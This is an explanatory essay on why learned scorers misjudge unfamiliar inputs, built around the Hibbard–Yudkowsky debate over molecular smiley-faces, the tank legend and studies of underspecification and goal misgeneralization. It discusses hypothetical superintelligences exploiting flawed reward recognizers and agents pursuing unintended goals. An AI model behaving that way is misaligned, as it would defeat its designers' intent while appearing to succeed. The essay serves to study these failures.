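# Telling a badly extrapolated concept from a wrongly learned one

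## Learned scorers, natural inputs and the example of the smiling face

Many machine-learning systems take an input and return a number or label meant to show how well the input fits some concept. A spam filter does this for e-mail and a face detector for images, and a chatbot's developers may train a separate program to rate its answers. Such a learned function is a scorer. The intended concept is what its designers want it to track, such as spam, faces or good answers.

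Two different faults can make a scorer give a high score to something that deserves a low one. In a wrong-concept failure, the scorer has learned a different concept that happened to agree with the intended one in training. In an extrapolation failure, the scorer has the intended concept on ordinary inputs, but its scores for very unfamiliar inputs follow no particular rule. Someone who sees only the wrong score cannot tell which fault caused it. The distinction matters to people who hope that a machine could learn human values from examples, because such a machine would eventually act in situations that the examples did not cover.

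### Fitting and testing a scorer

Nobody gives a face detector a definition of a face. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, described the usual procedure for neural networks in terms that still hold. The modeller decides how to represent inputs and outputs as numbers, picks a set of example inputs, and pairs each one with the output that the network ought to give. A learning rule then adjusts the strengths of the network's connections until the outputs come out right on the examples. In symbols, the scorer is a function f_θ(x), where x is the input and θ stands for all the adjustable strengths. Training looks for a θ that makes the total error on the labelled examples small, for instance the sum

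Σ (f_θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

where yᵢ is the label that people gave to example xᵢ. Only the examples enter this sum. The finished function nevertheless has a value for every input of the right format, so a face detector returns a face score for a photograph of gravel or a screen of static. Unless someone has built in a way to abstain, that number looks like any other.

The training distribution is the range of inputs from which the training examples come, together with how often each kind occurs. For a face detector, it might be the photographs that people post online, with many adults in daylight, fewer newborns and hardly any electron micrographs. Engineers normally hold out some labelled examples from training and test the scorer on them afterwards. If it gets 98 per cent of them right, they have good reason to expect about 98 per cent on further photographs from the same source. But as Eliezer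 Yudkowsky (2008) writes in *Magical Categories*, if the real problems come from a different process than the training problems, "there is no statistical guarantee from past success to future success".

He backed this with a count. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65536 possible images, a number with nearly 20,000 digits. If a concept is any way of sorting all those images into yes and no, there are 2^(2^65536) concepts. Each labelled image rules out half of the remaining concepts. A million labelled images lower the exponent by a million, and a held-out test on another thousand lowers it by a thousand more, but these reductions are negligible compared with 2^65536. The learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some of the functions that fit the data over others, determines which of the remaining concepts it learns.

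The count shows that labels alone cannot fix a concept, but not that real learners choose badly. Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote that networks with different starting settings can agree on the training cases and differ completely on new inputs. Later results have been more encouraging. Torralba and Efros, whose 2011 experiments *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* discusses, trained classifiers on one public collection of photographs and tested them on another. The accuracy of a car classifier trained on the ImageNet collection fell from 57 to 36 per cent when it was tested on cars from another collection, PASCAL. That is a large drop, but performance did not fall to nearly zero in any of their pairings. Both collections consist of ordinary photographs, though, so the result only covers inputs fairly close to the training distribution.

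A natural input is the kind that turns up when nobody is searching for a high or incorrect score, such as the next photograph in a queue or the next patient's scan. An off-distribution input is the kind that the training distribution almost never produces. An input can be both, such as a scan from a hospital's new scanner whose images look unlike the old ones.

### Judging and searching

The inputs a scorer receives depend on how people use it. They can have it rate inputs that come from the world, or have a program search possible inputs for the one it rates highest. Suppose a face detector gives an absurdly high score to one image in a billion. Someone sorting holiday photographs will probably never come across such an image, but a program that searches all possible images for the top score may well return one, because it selects high scores whether or not they are correct.

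*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* recounts how this happened to Mishra and colleagues in 2017 with simulated robots. Their planner used a learned model of physics to search for actions that would earn a high reward. With some of the models they tried, it found plans in which an object moved without anything touching it, or the robot's arm passed through the object. The model predicted high rewards for these plans, but the robot did not earn those rewards when it carried the plans out. A physics model is not strictly a scorer, but the mechanism is the same, because the search led to situations that the model's training data did not cover.

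### Hibbard's proposal

The best-known argument over such a case began with a proposal for making superhuman machines safe. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, distrusted written rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because rules are ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted machines to have an innate love of humans instead. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever behaviour led to it. Hibbard saw some of the dangers, and warned against reducing the values to a single number such as average happiness, which might reward a machine for the deaths of unhappy people.

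The recognizer would at first judge the expressions that people happened to have. After the second step, it would be the target of a very capable search. Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected on a mailing list in May 2003 that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy the recognizer too. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that this would be true only of a crude stimulus-response device. He argued that an intelligent mind would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with family life, food, freedom and friends. As evidence, he said that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice and that it had never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

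Three years after the mannequin example, Yudkowsky quoted Hibbard's plan in a 2006 draft of his chapter for the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2007). He asked whether a superintelligence built on the plan would tile the galaxy "with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recognizer that outperformed any living person and would "certainly not be fooled" by such things. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) went further and called the scenario contradictory, since it requires an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley from a human face.

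Yudkowsky (2006) answered that a superintelligence would certainly notice the difference between a molecule and a face, since any two different images are different strings of ones and zeros. But it might still put both in the "plus" heap. Nothing in an image itself marks it as a positive example. As he wrote in 2008, "It's only a positive example relative to some particular concept."

This resolves the contradiction, but Hibbard had a better argument. He pointed out that people agree very widely about what is and is not a human, and that a capable learner rewarded for agreeing with people will learn to classify as they do. But a system could predict what people would call a molecular smiley without having values that use the prediction. If engineers hard-wire the recognizer early, its scores will still steer the system once it is more intelligent, whatever it learns about human opinion.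 Hibbard had by then dropped the hard-wiring from his proposal in favour of a recognizer that would keep learning from people's agreement. Yudkowsky thought this made no relevant difference. He argued that by the time the AI could make molecular smileys in bulk, their vast number would far outweigh people's frowns.

### The tank classifier

The draft chapter compared Hibbard's plan to a story that computer scientists had been telling for decades. In the version that *Magical Categories* repeats, US Army researchers take 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train a neural network on half of each set, and it classifies all the remaining photographs correctly. The Pentagon then tries the network on photographs of its own and finds that it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny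 ones, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The researchers' test could not reveal this because the the held-out photographs had the same difference in weather.

The tank failure probably never happened. Yudkowsky wrote that the parable "might or might not be fact", and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which collects several dozen tellings and related anecdotes, finds no first-hand report of any tank story. The versions disagree about the decade, the country, the tanks and the clue. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, who printed an early version and called it a legend, reverse the weather and put the tanks in sunshine. The story probably began with the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled standing up after a talk in the early 1960s to suggest that a tank-detecting network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. As far as anyone knows, nobody established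 that he was right. Kanal and Randall, who worked on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs at that time, reported no such failure, and preliminary studies for the work already used a processing step that removes overall brightness.

The same kind of mistake occurs in practice. The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, whom the essay quotes, once trained a classifier on photographs of 54 classes of insects. His student assistants had photographed the specimens in alcohol, one class at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, an image that marks which parts of a photograph drive the output, showed that it relied on the bubbles rather than the insects.

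### Two readings of the molecular smiley

After the tank story, it is natural to read the molecular smiley as another wrongly learned concept. On that reading, Hibbard's recognizer learned "smile shape" instead of "happy person". The two go together in photographs of people, but the molecule has the shape without a person. The recognizer gives it a high score by the same rule it used from the start. Some of what Yudkowsky wrote fits this reading well, especially his warning in the message of 12 June 2006 that an AI may sort the training examples by "a very different method" from the one people used.

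Other passages fit an extrapolation failure at least as well. Yudkowsky argued a week earlier that a young AI cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody ever gets to tell it that they do not count. A recognizer trained without that correction might have learned human smiles as well as anyone could ask and still have no basis for judging molecules, but it scores them anyway. If a search finds a molecule with a high score, that score is an accident of how the function continues into a region without examples. Both readings accept that examples are missing, but they differ over whether the scores in that region follow a stable rule or nothing in particular.

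The exchange does not settle which of these Yudkowsky meant. His worked example in *Magical Categories* has a training set with three smiles marked plus and a number of frowns, cats, boats and cars marked minus. The grown-up AI then meets new items, among them a fourth smile and two molecular smiley-faces. It can put only the human smile with the pluses, or the molecular ones as well, and either sorting fits the training labels. Even a look at the finished heaps would not reveal the concept behind them, since "more than one concept can project the same shadow onto the combined dataset". For his purpose, which was to show that the labels do not force the answer people want, he had no need to choose. Dreyfus and Dreyfus had seen the ambiguity in 1992. When a network makes an unexpected association, they asked, has it failed to generalize, or has it been acting on a different definition of the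 type all along? (The question came back much later, in a dispute over computer-generated faces.)

The 2008 text also describes another problem that is easy to confuse with these two. Suppose the recognizer did learn exactly which human expressions count as smiles. A superintelligence that maximized smiles, Yudkowsky wrote, would then "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile, and start xeroxing". Here the designers made the mistake, by choosing smiles as the target when they cared about happiness.

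An engineer repairing the recognizer would want to know which reading was true. If the recognizer had learned smile shape, the fix would be to change the training examples. Dietterich's lesson from the bubbles was to randomize the order of the photographs so that nothing irrelevant lines up with the labels. The equivalent for Hibbard's machine would be to include happy people with straight faces, unhappy people with polite smiles, and masks and drawings labeled as negative examples. Another million snapshots of cheerful people smiling would not help, since happiness and smile shape fit those equally well.

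If the recognizer was sound on people and arbitrary on molecules, the engineer could leave it unchanged and work on the search. Mishra and colleagues did something like this for their robots. They combined their model with a prior over actions, to keep the planner close to what the training data covered, and the robots then behaved much as the model predicted. Labelling a batch of molecular smileys as minus might correct the scores for molecular smileys but not for the next strange region. Restricting the search would do little for a recognizer that had learned smile shape, because it would still mistake a miserable person's polite smile for happiness, and such smiles are common in ordinary photographs.

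## The two failures defined

Write c for the intended concept, so that c(x) is the score that input x ought to get. Write f for the scorer that training produced and D for the training distribution. Both failures start from the same success, which is that f is close to c on inputs drawn from D:

E_{x∼D} |f(x) − c(x)| ≤ ε

Here E_{x∼D} is the average over inputs drawn from D, and ε is some small number.

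In a wrong-concept failure, there is a rival concept c′ that is also close to c on D, differs from c on some inputs off D, and predicts what f does there. The rival has to be stable, so c′ should still predict the scores if engineers retrain the scorer with another random seed (the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the examples). In an extrapolation failure, no such rival exists, and the values of f off D change with the seed or with some other incidental training choice that makes no visible difference on D. Someone who knows c′ can work out in advance which unfamiliar inputs the scorer will misjudge, but without a rival, the only way to find out is to run the scorer on them.

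D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) drew nearly the same distinction in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They argued that two identically trained models should show the same defects if the training data differ in structure from the cases the models will face. As an example, they cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. But identically trained models can diverge if many solutions fit the training distribution equally well. They trained ten classifiers of diabetic eye disease that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of the last training stage. Two of these classifiers had almost the same calibration (how closely the stated probability of disease matches its actual frequency) on the four types of camera in the training data, but clearly different calibration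 on a fifth type.

Their division differs slightly from the one above. The ink marks carried information about the doctors' judgment that the image alone may lack, so a classifier that used them could do better in training than the intended concept. A rival concept only has to do about as well as the intended one. Also, one of their diverging models may follow a clear shortcut that the others do not.

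### A scorer with three weights

A very small scorer can have both failures at once. Let each input consist of three numbers, x = (x₁, x₂, x₃), and let the intended concept be the first of them, c(x) = x₁. In every training example the first two numbers are equal and the third is zero, so the inputs have the form (a, a, 0) and the label is a. One can think of x₁ as the happiness of a person in a photograph, x₂ as the curve of the mouth, and x₃ as something found only in molecules. The scorer is linear:

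f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Gradient descent trains it by repeatedly moving the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For an example (a, a, 0) and half the squared error, one step of size η changes the weights by

Δw = −η a² (w₁ + w₂ − 1) · (1, 1, 0)

The first two weights therefore move by equal amounts until they add up to 1. The third never moves, because x₃ is zero in all the examples.

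| | Run A | Run B | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | (0, 0, 0.3) | (0, 0, −0.4) | |
| Final weights | (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.5, −0.4) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Score for (2, 2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Score for (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Score for (0, 0, 10) | 3 | −4 | 0 |

Both runs end with zero training error, and both give (0, 1, 0), a curved mouth without happiness, the same wrong score of 0.5. The rival concept c′(x) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 fits every training example and predicts both runs' scores on any input whose third number is zero, including this one. On (0, 0, 10) the runs give 3 and −4, and these scores come entirely from where the third weight happened to start in each run.

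The two errors respond to different repairs. Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Suppose a is 1 in all the examples, the step size is 0.1 and the decay strength is 0.01. Each step then multiplies the third weight by 0.999. After 5,000 steps, run A's third weight has fallen from 0.3 to about 0.002, and its score for (0, 0, 10) from 3 to about 0.02. The first two weights settle at 1/2.01, or about 0.4975, so the error on (0, 1, 0) hardly changes.

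If we leave out weight decay and instead add one training example, (1, 0, 0) with the label 1, then w₁ must be 1. The older examples still require w₁ + w₂ = 1, so w₂ must be 0, and the score for (0, 1, 0) is now correct. But the new example has a zero in third place like the others, so the third weight stays at 0.3 or −0.4 and the scores for (0, 0, 10) are as wrong as before.

### Where the rival's stability comes from

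The training inputs fix only the sum w₁ + w₂. They leave w₃ and the difference w₁ − w₂ open, and gradient descent changes neither. The difference ended at zero in both runs because it started at zero. If the first two weights had started at 0.6 and −0.2, they would have ended at 0.9 and 0.1, and if they had started at −0.3 and 0.5, they would have ended at 0.1 and 0.9. The score for (0, 1, 0) would have been 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. If every run started with three random weights, the split between x₁ and x₂ would be as arbitrary as the third weight, and both errors would count as extrapolation failures under the definitions.

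So the learner's inductive bias, not the data alone, makes (x₁ + x₂)/2 a stable rival. In this case, the bias comes from starting the first two weights at the same value. A random starting weight also favours one fitting function over the others, but it differs from run to run, and a stable rival needs a bias that stays the same.

Weight decay is a bias of this kind. It also multiplies w₁ − w₂ by 0.999 at each step, so runs that started with different splits all drift towards equal weights. Weight decay thus fixes the arbitrary scores on (0, 0, 10), but it would turn an arbitrary split between x₁ and x₂ into a stable wrong concept. Even the fix depends on luck, in a sense, because zero is the right third weight only if the intended concept ignores x₃. If the designers had wanted x₁ + x₃, they could have used the same training examples, and weight decay would have led every run to the same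 mistake about x₃.

Untrained weights also occur in networks larger than a tiny linear scorer. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied networks whose training data lie in a flat subspace of the input space, as the inputs (a, a, 0) lie along a line. The parts of the first-layer weights perpendicular to that subspace keep their starting values throughout training. They proved that if the data leave enough directions unused, a fairly small step perpendicular to the data flips the network's label, and the same direction works for every input. Smaller starting weights or weight decay shrink these perpendicular parts. In a slightly deeper network they trained on handwritten digits reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights pushed the nearest errors perpendicular to the data further away but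 had almost no effect on errors within the data's subspace.

D'Amour and colleagues give an example with higher stakes. Case counts from the first weeks of an epidemic show how fast infections are growing, which is the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, but not either rate separately. Two models fitted from different starting values can therefore match the early counts equally well but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

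### Every function is a concept

The definition of a wrong-concept failure is open to a serious objection if any function can serve as the rival concept. Run A's final function, 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.3x₃, would then qualify, because it fits all the training examples and predicts run A's scores perfectly on every input. By the same reasoning, every scorer that errs off the training distribution would have learned a wrong concept, its own final function, and there would be no extrapolation failures.

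The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* is about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misjudges them but people do not. It considers the possibility that a supposed bird classifier has really learned "a squiggly alien set in imagespace", and later warns of a function that is right on nearly all natural inputs but behaves very differently on highly optimized ones. Both descriptions could apply to the same classifier. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, raised a similar problem with Ilyas and colleagues' definition of non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the label on real data but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. He called the definition vacuous because for every robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data.

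The trouble gets worse if all the ways of sorting images into yes and no count equally as concepts. Any two images then get a yes together from exactly a quarter of them, so a photograph of a smile has as much in common with a photograph of a boat as with another smile. Anyone who says that a scorer has learned the wrong concept has therefore already favoured some concepts over others. (Philosophical accounts of what a thought is about have to deal with much the same problem.)

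### Which concepts should count

The definition already gives one answer by requiring the rival to be stable across training runs. This rules out run A's function, which doesn't help predict run B. We can apply this criterion without deciding which concepts are natural, but the result depends on what the engineers vary between runs. If they always started from (0, 0, 0.3), the third weight would be perfectly stable.

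Stability can also pick out functions that nobody would call concepts. If a linear scorer with 1,000 input features is trained on 300 examples, with all its weights starting at zero, gradient descent always arrives at the smallest weights that fit the data, a solution D'Amour and colleagues use in their analysis. The scorer's outputs off the training distribution are therefore identical from run to run, but its weights may not measure anything a person could put into words.

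This suggests asking for a rival that is short to describe, which would allow the average of x₁ and x₂ but rule out a list of a thousand unrelated weights. But length depends on the vocabulary, as the textbook section *7.6 Limitations* points out about simple hypotheses in general. In terms of x₁ and x₂, the intended concept x₁ is shorter than its rival (x₁ + x₂)/2. In terms of u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂, the rival is shorter, because it becomes u/2 while the intended concept becomes (u + v)/2. The thousand weights also become short to describe if the description may mention the data, as in "the smallest weights that fit these 300 examples".

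The remaining option is to change inputs deliberately and see which concept predicts the result. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a program that had learned to play a platform game in which a coin always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the program usually ignored it and ran to the end. "Move right" and "move to the wall" both explain that, so they ran further experiments to separate the two, and the results fit "move right" better. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measures such differences by scoring agents on a rival goal that played no part in training, using game levels where the rival and true goals require different actions. Such tests can only compare rivals that somebody has thought of.

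Langosco and colleagues also face the objection about empty concepts in their formal definition, but in terms of goals. They compare two explanations of an agent's behaviour: a mixture of agents that pursue various reward functions, weighted by how plausible each function was beforehand, and a mixture of fixed policies that pursue nothing in particular. The agent counts as having a wrong goal if it earns little of the intended reward and its behaviour is more probable under the mixture of goal-seekers. This test depends on the prior weights, because any behaviour could look like the pursuit of a goal if every possible policy had a heavily weighted reward function made to fit it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, handle this less formally by requiring a "non-trivial task" at which the agent does nearly as well as possible. The line is harder to draw for classifiers,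 as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge. A scorer only produces a score, so it lacks the separate evidence of skill that an agent gives when it avoids obstacles on its way to the wrong place.

### Where the criteria disagree

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) provides a good case for comparing the criteria. The researchers trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to label strings of parentheses as true or false. The true strings were properly nested, like "(()())", and the false ones had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network could therefore get every label right by checking the nesting or just by counting. The two rules give different labels for strings such as "))((", which have equal counts but are not nested, and the training data included no such strings. All the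 networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on ordinary strings.

Suppose the intended concept is proper nesting. Li and colleagues trained 60 of their 90 single-layer networks with weight decay, and all 60 followed the rival counting rule. The three criteria agree in this case, because the counting rule is stable and short, and it predicts what the networks do with strings constructed to test it.

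The networks with three layers are harder to classify. Five of them accepted every separating string, as the counting rule predicts, while 13 rejected at least 90 per cent of these strings. Across the whole experiment, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the examples could shift the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points. Considered alone, a network that counts has plainly learned a short and predictive rival concept. But if retraining produces a network that checks the nesting, the rival concept is not stable, and the definitions given at the start classify the same error as an extrapolation failure.

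Another group fits neither description well. Of the 30 single-layer networks that Li and colleagues trained without weight decay, 18 accepted separating strings that began with an opening parenthesis and rejected the rest. This very short rule predicts the networks' outputs on those strings almost perfectly. But it mislabels half of the negative training examples, so it is not a rival concept, and the networks must have used something else on ordinary strings. Li and colleagues suspect that a mechanism from early in training remained, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. By the definitions this is an extrapolation failure, since no rival that fits the training data explains it, even though the scores are not arbitrary.

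We also can't predict which rule a learner will prefer by asking which is simplest. Weight decay, which is supposed to favour simple solutions, pushed networks with one or three layers towards counting and networks with two layers towards nesting. Li and colleagues stress that their networks cluster around rules, but many followed no clear rule, and only 53 per cent ended up within 20 percentage points of what counting or nesting predicts.

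Researchers can also deliberately change the inside of a network, but what they conclude about it may depend on the inputs they test. Li and colleagues forced every attention head, a component that controls which earlier symbols the network draws on, to spread its attention evenly. Accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6 per cent on average, while behaviour on the separating strings changed a great deal. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. An engineer who used this method only on familiar inputs would have learned little about what the network relies on for unfamiliar ones.

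Which criterion should take priority depends on what the engineer has to decide. An engineer about to use a particular scorer needs to foresee its errors, so a rival that predicts this scorer is enough, even if the next training run would produce a different one. Stability matters more when the engineer is revising the training procedure and needs to know which errors will recur.

### Errors inside the training distribution

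Some errors that a search finds are within the training distribution. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart points drawn uniformly from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no mistakes on a fresh sample of 20 million. The researchers then started from random points and moved along the sphere in whatever direction increased the network's error. On the inner sphere, they found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

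A simpler network shows how this can happen. Its boundary between the classes is an ellipsoid,

Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1

where the zᵢ are the 500 coordinates of the input after a rotation, and training sets the coefficients αᵢ. The network makes no errors on either sphere if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.69, or about 0.59, and 1. Trained on a million points, it again made no mistakes on 20 million fresh ones. But 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the permitted range, according to the paper's text, which estimates the error rate at 10⁻²⁰. (A caption in the same paper gives 394 coefficients and 10⁻¹¹.) The network gets away with this because a random point spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so the sum comes close to an average of the coefficients. If that average is 0.8, the sum is about 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one, safely on either side of 1. Only a point that lies mostly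 along badly fitted axes gives the wrong answer.

This hardly counts as an extrapolation failure, because the errors occur on the same spheres as the training points and close to typical ones. Calling the misclassified points a "kind" of input that D almost never produces would make any rare error off-distribution by definition. Training the simpler network on 50 million points instead of one million removed the problem, and all its coefficients came out right.

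The closeness of the errors can also be explained without a rival concept. Gilmer and colleagues proved that, for this task, any model's error rate limits how far away its errors can be on average. By their formula, a model that misclassifies 1 per cent of the inner sphere in 500 dimensions must have errors at an average distance of roughly 0.1 or less. The limit does not carry over directly to real images. For handwritten digits, they constructed a set containing 1 per cent of the images that lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the rest, while an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors at an average distance of 1.3.

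The same task can also produce a genuine rival concept. Gilmer and colleagues calculated that, in 2,000 dimensions, a scorer that ignores 62 per cent of the coordinates and adds up the squares of the rest would still have an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁴. The scorer's rule, "length in some of the directions", is short and differs from the intended one, and it would predict the scorer's mistakes both on the spheres and away from them.

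### Both failures in one scorer

The scorer with three weights already mixed the two failures. On the input (0, 1, 10), where the correct score is 0, run A gives 3.5 and run B gives −3.5. Neither failure accounts for the whole of either error. If engineers can repeat the training many times, they can split the error of a particular run s into two parts:

f_s(x) − c(x) = [f̄(x) − c(x)] + [f_s(x) − f̄(x)]

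where f̄(x) is the average score over all the runs. The first bracket holds the error that the runs have in common, and the second holds what is peculiar to run s. If the third weight's starting values average zero, f̄(0, 1, 10) is 0.5, so run A's error of 3.5 consists of a shared 0.5 and an individual 3. Two runs would not have been enough to find this out, since the average of 3.5 and −3.5 is 0, which happens to be the correct score. A shared error also does not amount to a rival concept until someone finds a c′ that predicts it on other inputs.

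Image classifiers show the same mixture. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. Average accuracy was 75.9 per cent on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7 per cent on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The networks shared a drop of about 56 points, which is much larger than the spread between them, although D'Amour and colleagues emphasize that the spread widened.

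Networks with similar accuracy can still make different errors, however. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, the networks averaged 25.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Yet two of them typically gave different labels to 51 per cent of the images, compared with about 25 per cent of ordinary test images from the same classes. They agreed on the other 49 per cent, and both can have been right on at most about 26 per cent, so they must have made the same mistake on at least 23 per cent. A typical pair therefore had many errors in common and many that only one network made. Nakkiran had already found both kinds of adversarial example in a single image classifier.

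## Whether there is a fact about which concept a scorer has learned

The definitions in the last section distinguish the two failures by facts about retraining and prediction, but they leave open what would make it true that a scorer has one concept rather than another. Philosophers have asked the same question about human words and thoughts, and some of their arguments suggest that there is no such fact.

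### Grue and quus

Nelson Goodman's 1946 puzzle is about prediction. An object is grue if someone examines it before a chosen date, say 1 January 2030, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two hypotheses make different predictions about any emerald first dug up in 2031.

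Goodman argued that whether grue looks contrived, with a date in its definition, depends on the starting vocabulary. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) retells his argument for machine learning. Bleen is grue with blue and green exchanged. People who grew up with grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise", so green would look contrived to them. In much the same way, the average of x₁ and x₂ became simpler than x₁ once the variables changed. Finite evidence supports a prediction only together with some choice of categories.

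Saul Kripke's puzzle, from his 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, is about meaning. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Everyone has some limit of this kind. Someone asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another function, quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

You never told yourself what 68 + 57 should be, and all your past sums fit quus as well as they fit plus. So if you want to go on as before, perhaps you should answer 5. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes a passage in which Kripke observes that he had given himself only a finite number of examples of the function.

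Kripke called the suggestion crazy, but asked what fact about you makes it false. The sceptic lets you consult everything about your past behaviour and state of mind, so many readers think the puzzle is about whether such a fact exists, not only whether anyone could know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) goes through the candidates. A general instruction in your head does not help, because the sceptic can reinterpret its words too. Your disposition to answer with sums does not help either, because human dispositions do not extend to numbers too long for anyone to read, and the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only beyond that point. People also make mistakes, and if "plus" meant whatever you are disposed to answer, no settled habit could be a mistake.

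A trained scorer's weights determine an output for every possible input, so the problem of dispositions that run out does not arise, and there is a fact about which function the scorer computes. The problem about mistakes remains, because the designers would call some of its scores errors, and a complete list of its outputs would not show which ones.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They argue that what a model has learned about its training distribution carries over to new inputs if they follow the same distribution, but that nothing in the training data justifies assuming they will. They also tested models on addition. If a model had learned the rule, its accuracy should at worst decline gradually as the numbers get longer, because of limits of memory or precision.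 The models added almost perfectly up to the lengths in their training data and failed abruptly beyond them. Six remedies from the literature often raised the length at which the models failed, but none eliminated the abrupt failure.

The sharp drop in accuracy is good evidence that the models had not learned addition in general, but it doesn't show which failure occurred. A model that had learned something like quus would answer 5 to every long sum, whatever the seed, while a model with no rule for long sums might give different wrong answers in each run. Accuracy could be equally low in both cases because it only measures how many answers are right.

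### Cows on dark nights

Suppose that horses cause an internal state H in an animal, and that cows also cause it, but only on dark nights, when they look like horses. H might mean "horse", in which case it misrepresents the cow, or it might mean "horse or cow on a dark night", in which case it represents the cow correctly. Jerry Fodor made this famous in 1984 as the disjunction problem. It arises for anyone who thinks that a state is about whatever causes it. On that view error is impossible, because anything that causes H, including a cow on a dark night, is part of what H means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains the problem with dogs and foxes.

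We can put a scorer in place of the animal and a high score in place of H. The smile recognizer gives high scores to smiling people and to any molecular smileys that a search finds. If a high score means "human smile", the recognizer has the intended concept but misjudges the molecules, which is an extrapolation failure. If a high score means "human smile or molecular smiley", or just "smile shape", the recognizer applies its concept correctly to the molecules, but nobody wanted that concept, so this is a wrong-concept failure.

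The correspondence is not exact, because the cow errors are regular. Anyone who knows the animal can predict them, and if other animals with the same upbringing make them too, "horse or cow on a dark night" is a stable rival concept under the earlier definitions. A philosopher can still hold that H means "horse" and that the animals all make the same mistake. Cummins, in *Covariance II*, insists that such cases exist, since a person may systematically mistake shrews for mice. The definitions classify errors by how regular they are, so they don't settle the disjunction problem, which is to explain what would make a regular response an error at all.

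An early suggestion was to count only the causes of H that operate in normal conditions, such as daylight. Cows do not cause H in daylight, so H would mean "horse". Fodor asked why daylight should fix what H means at night. H might mean "horse" in good light and "horse or cow" in bad light. The same question arises about a recognizer tested only on ordinary photographs.

### Content fixed during learning

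Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that training determines what a state represents. On his account, a state carries the information that p if the probability of p, given the state, is 1. During a learning period, a teacher makes sure that the light is good and that only horses cause a state H in the learner, and H acquires the function of indicating horses. After that period, a cow may cause H, and H then misrepresents the cow as a horse.

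On this view, the smile recognizer's error is an extrapolation failure. In training, only smiling people received high scores, so a high score came to mean a smiling person, and the molecule's high score is a mistake.

Some objections to Dretske matter less for machines. Fodor doubted that anyone could say when a child has finished learning a word, but engineers know when they stopped changing a recognizer's weights, unless they keep training it, as Hibbard later proposed. Cummins objected that learners seldom become perfect indicators of anything. This objection does apply to a recognizer that was 98 per cent accurate in training, because it never met the condition of probability 1. One could lower the threshold, but Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, doubt that there is a principled reason to set it at, say, 0.95 rather than 0.949.

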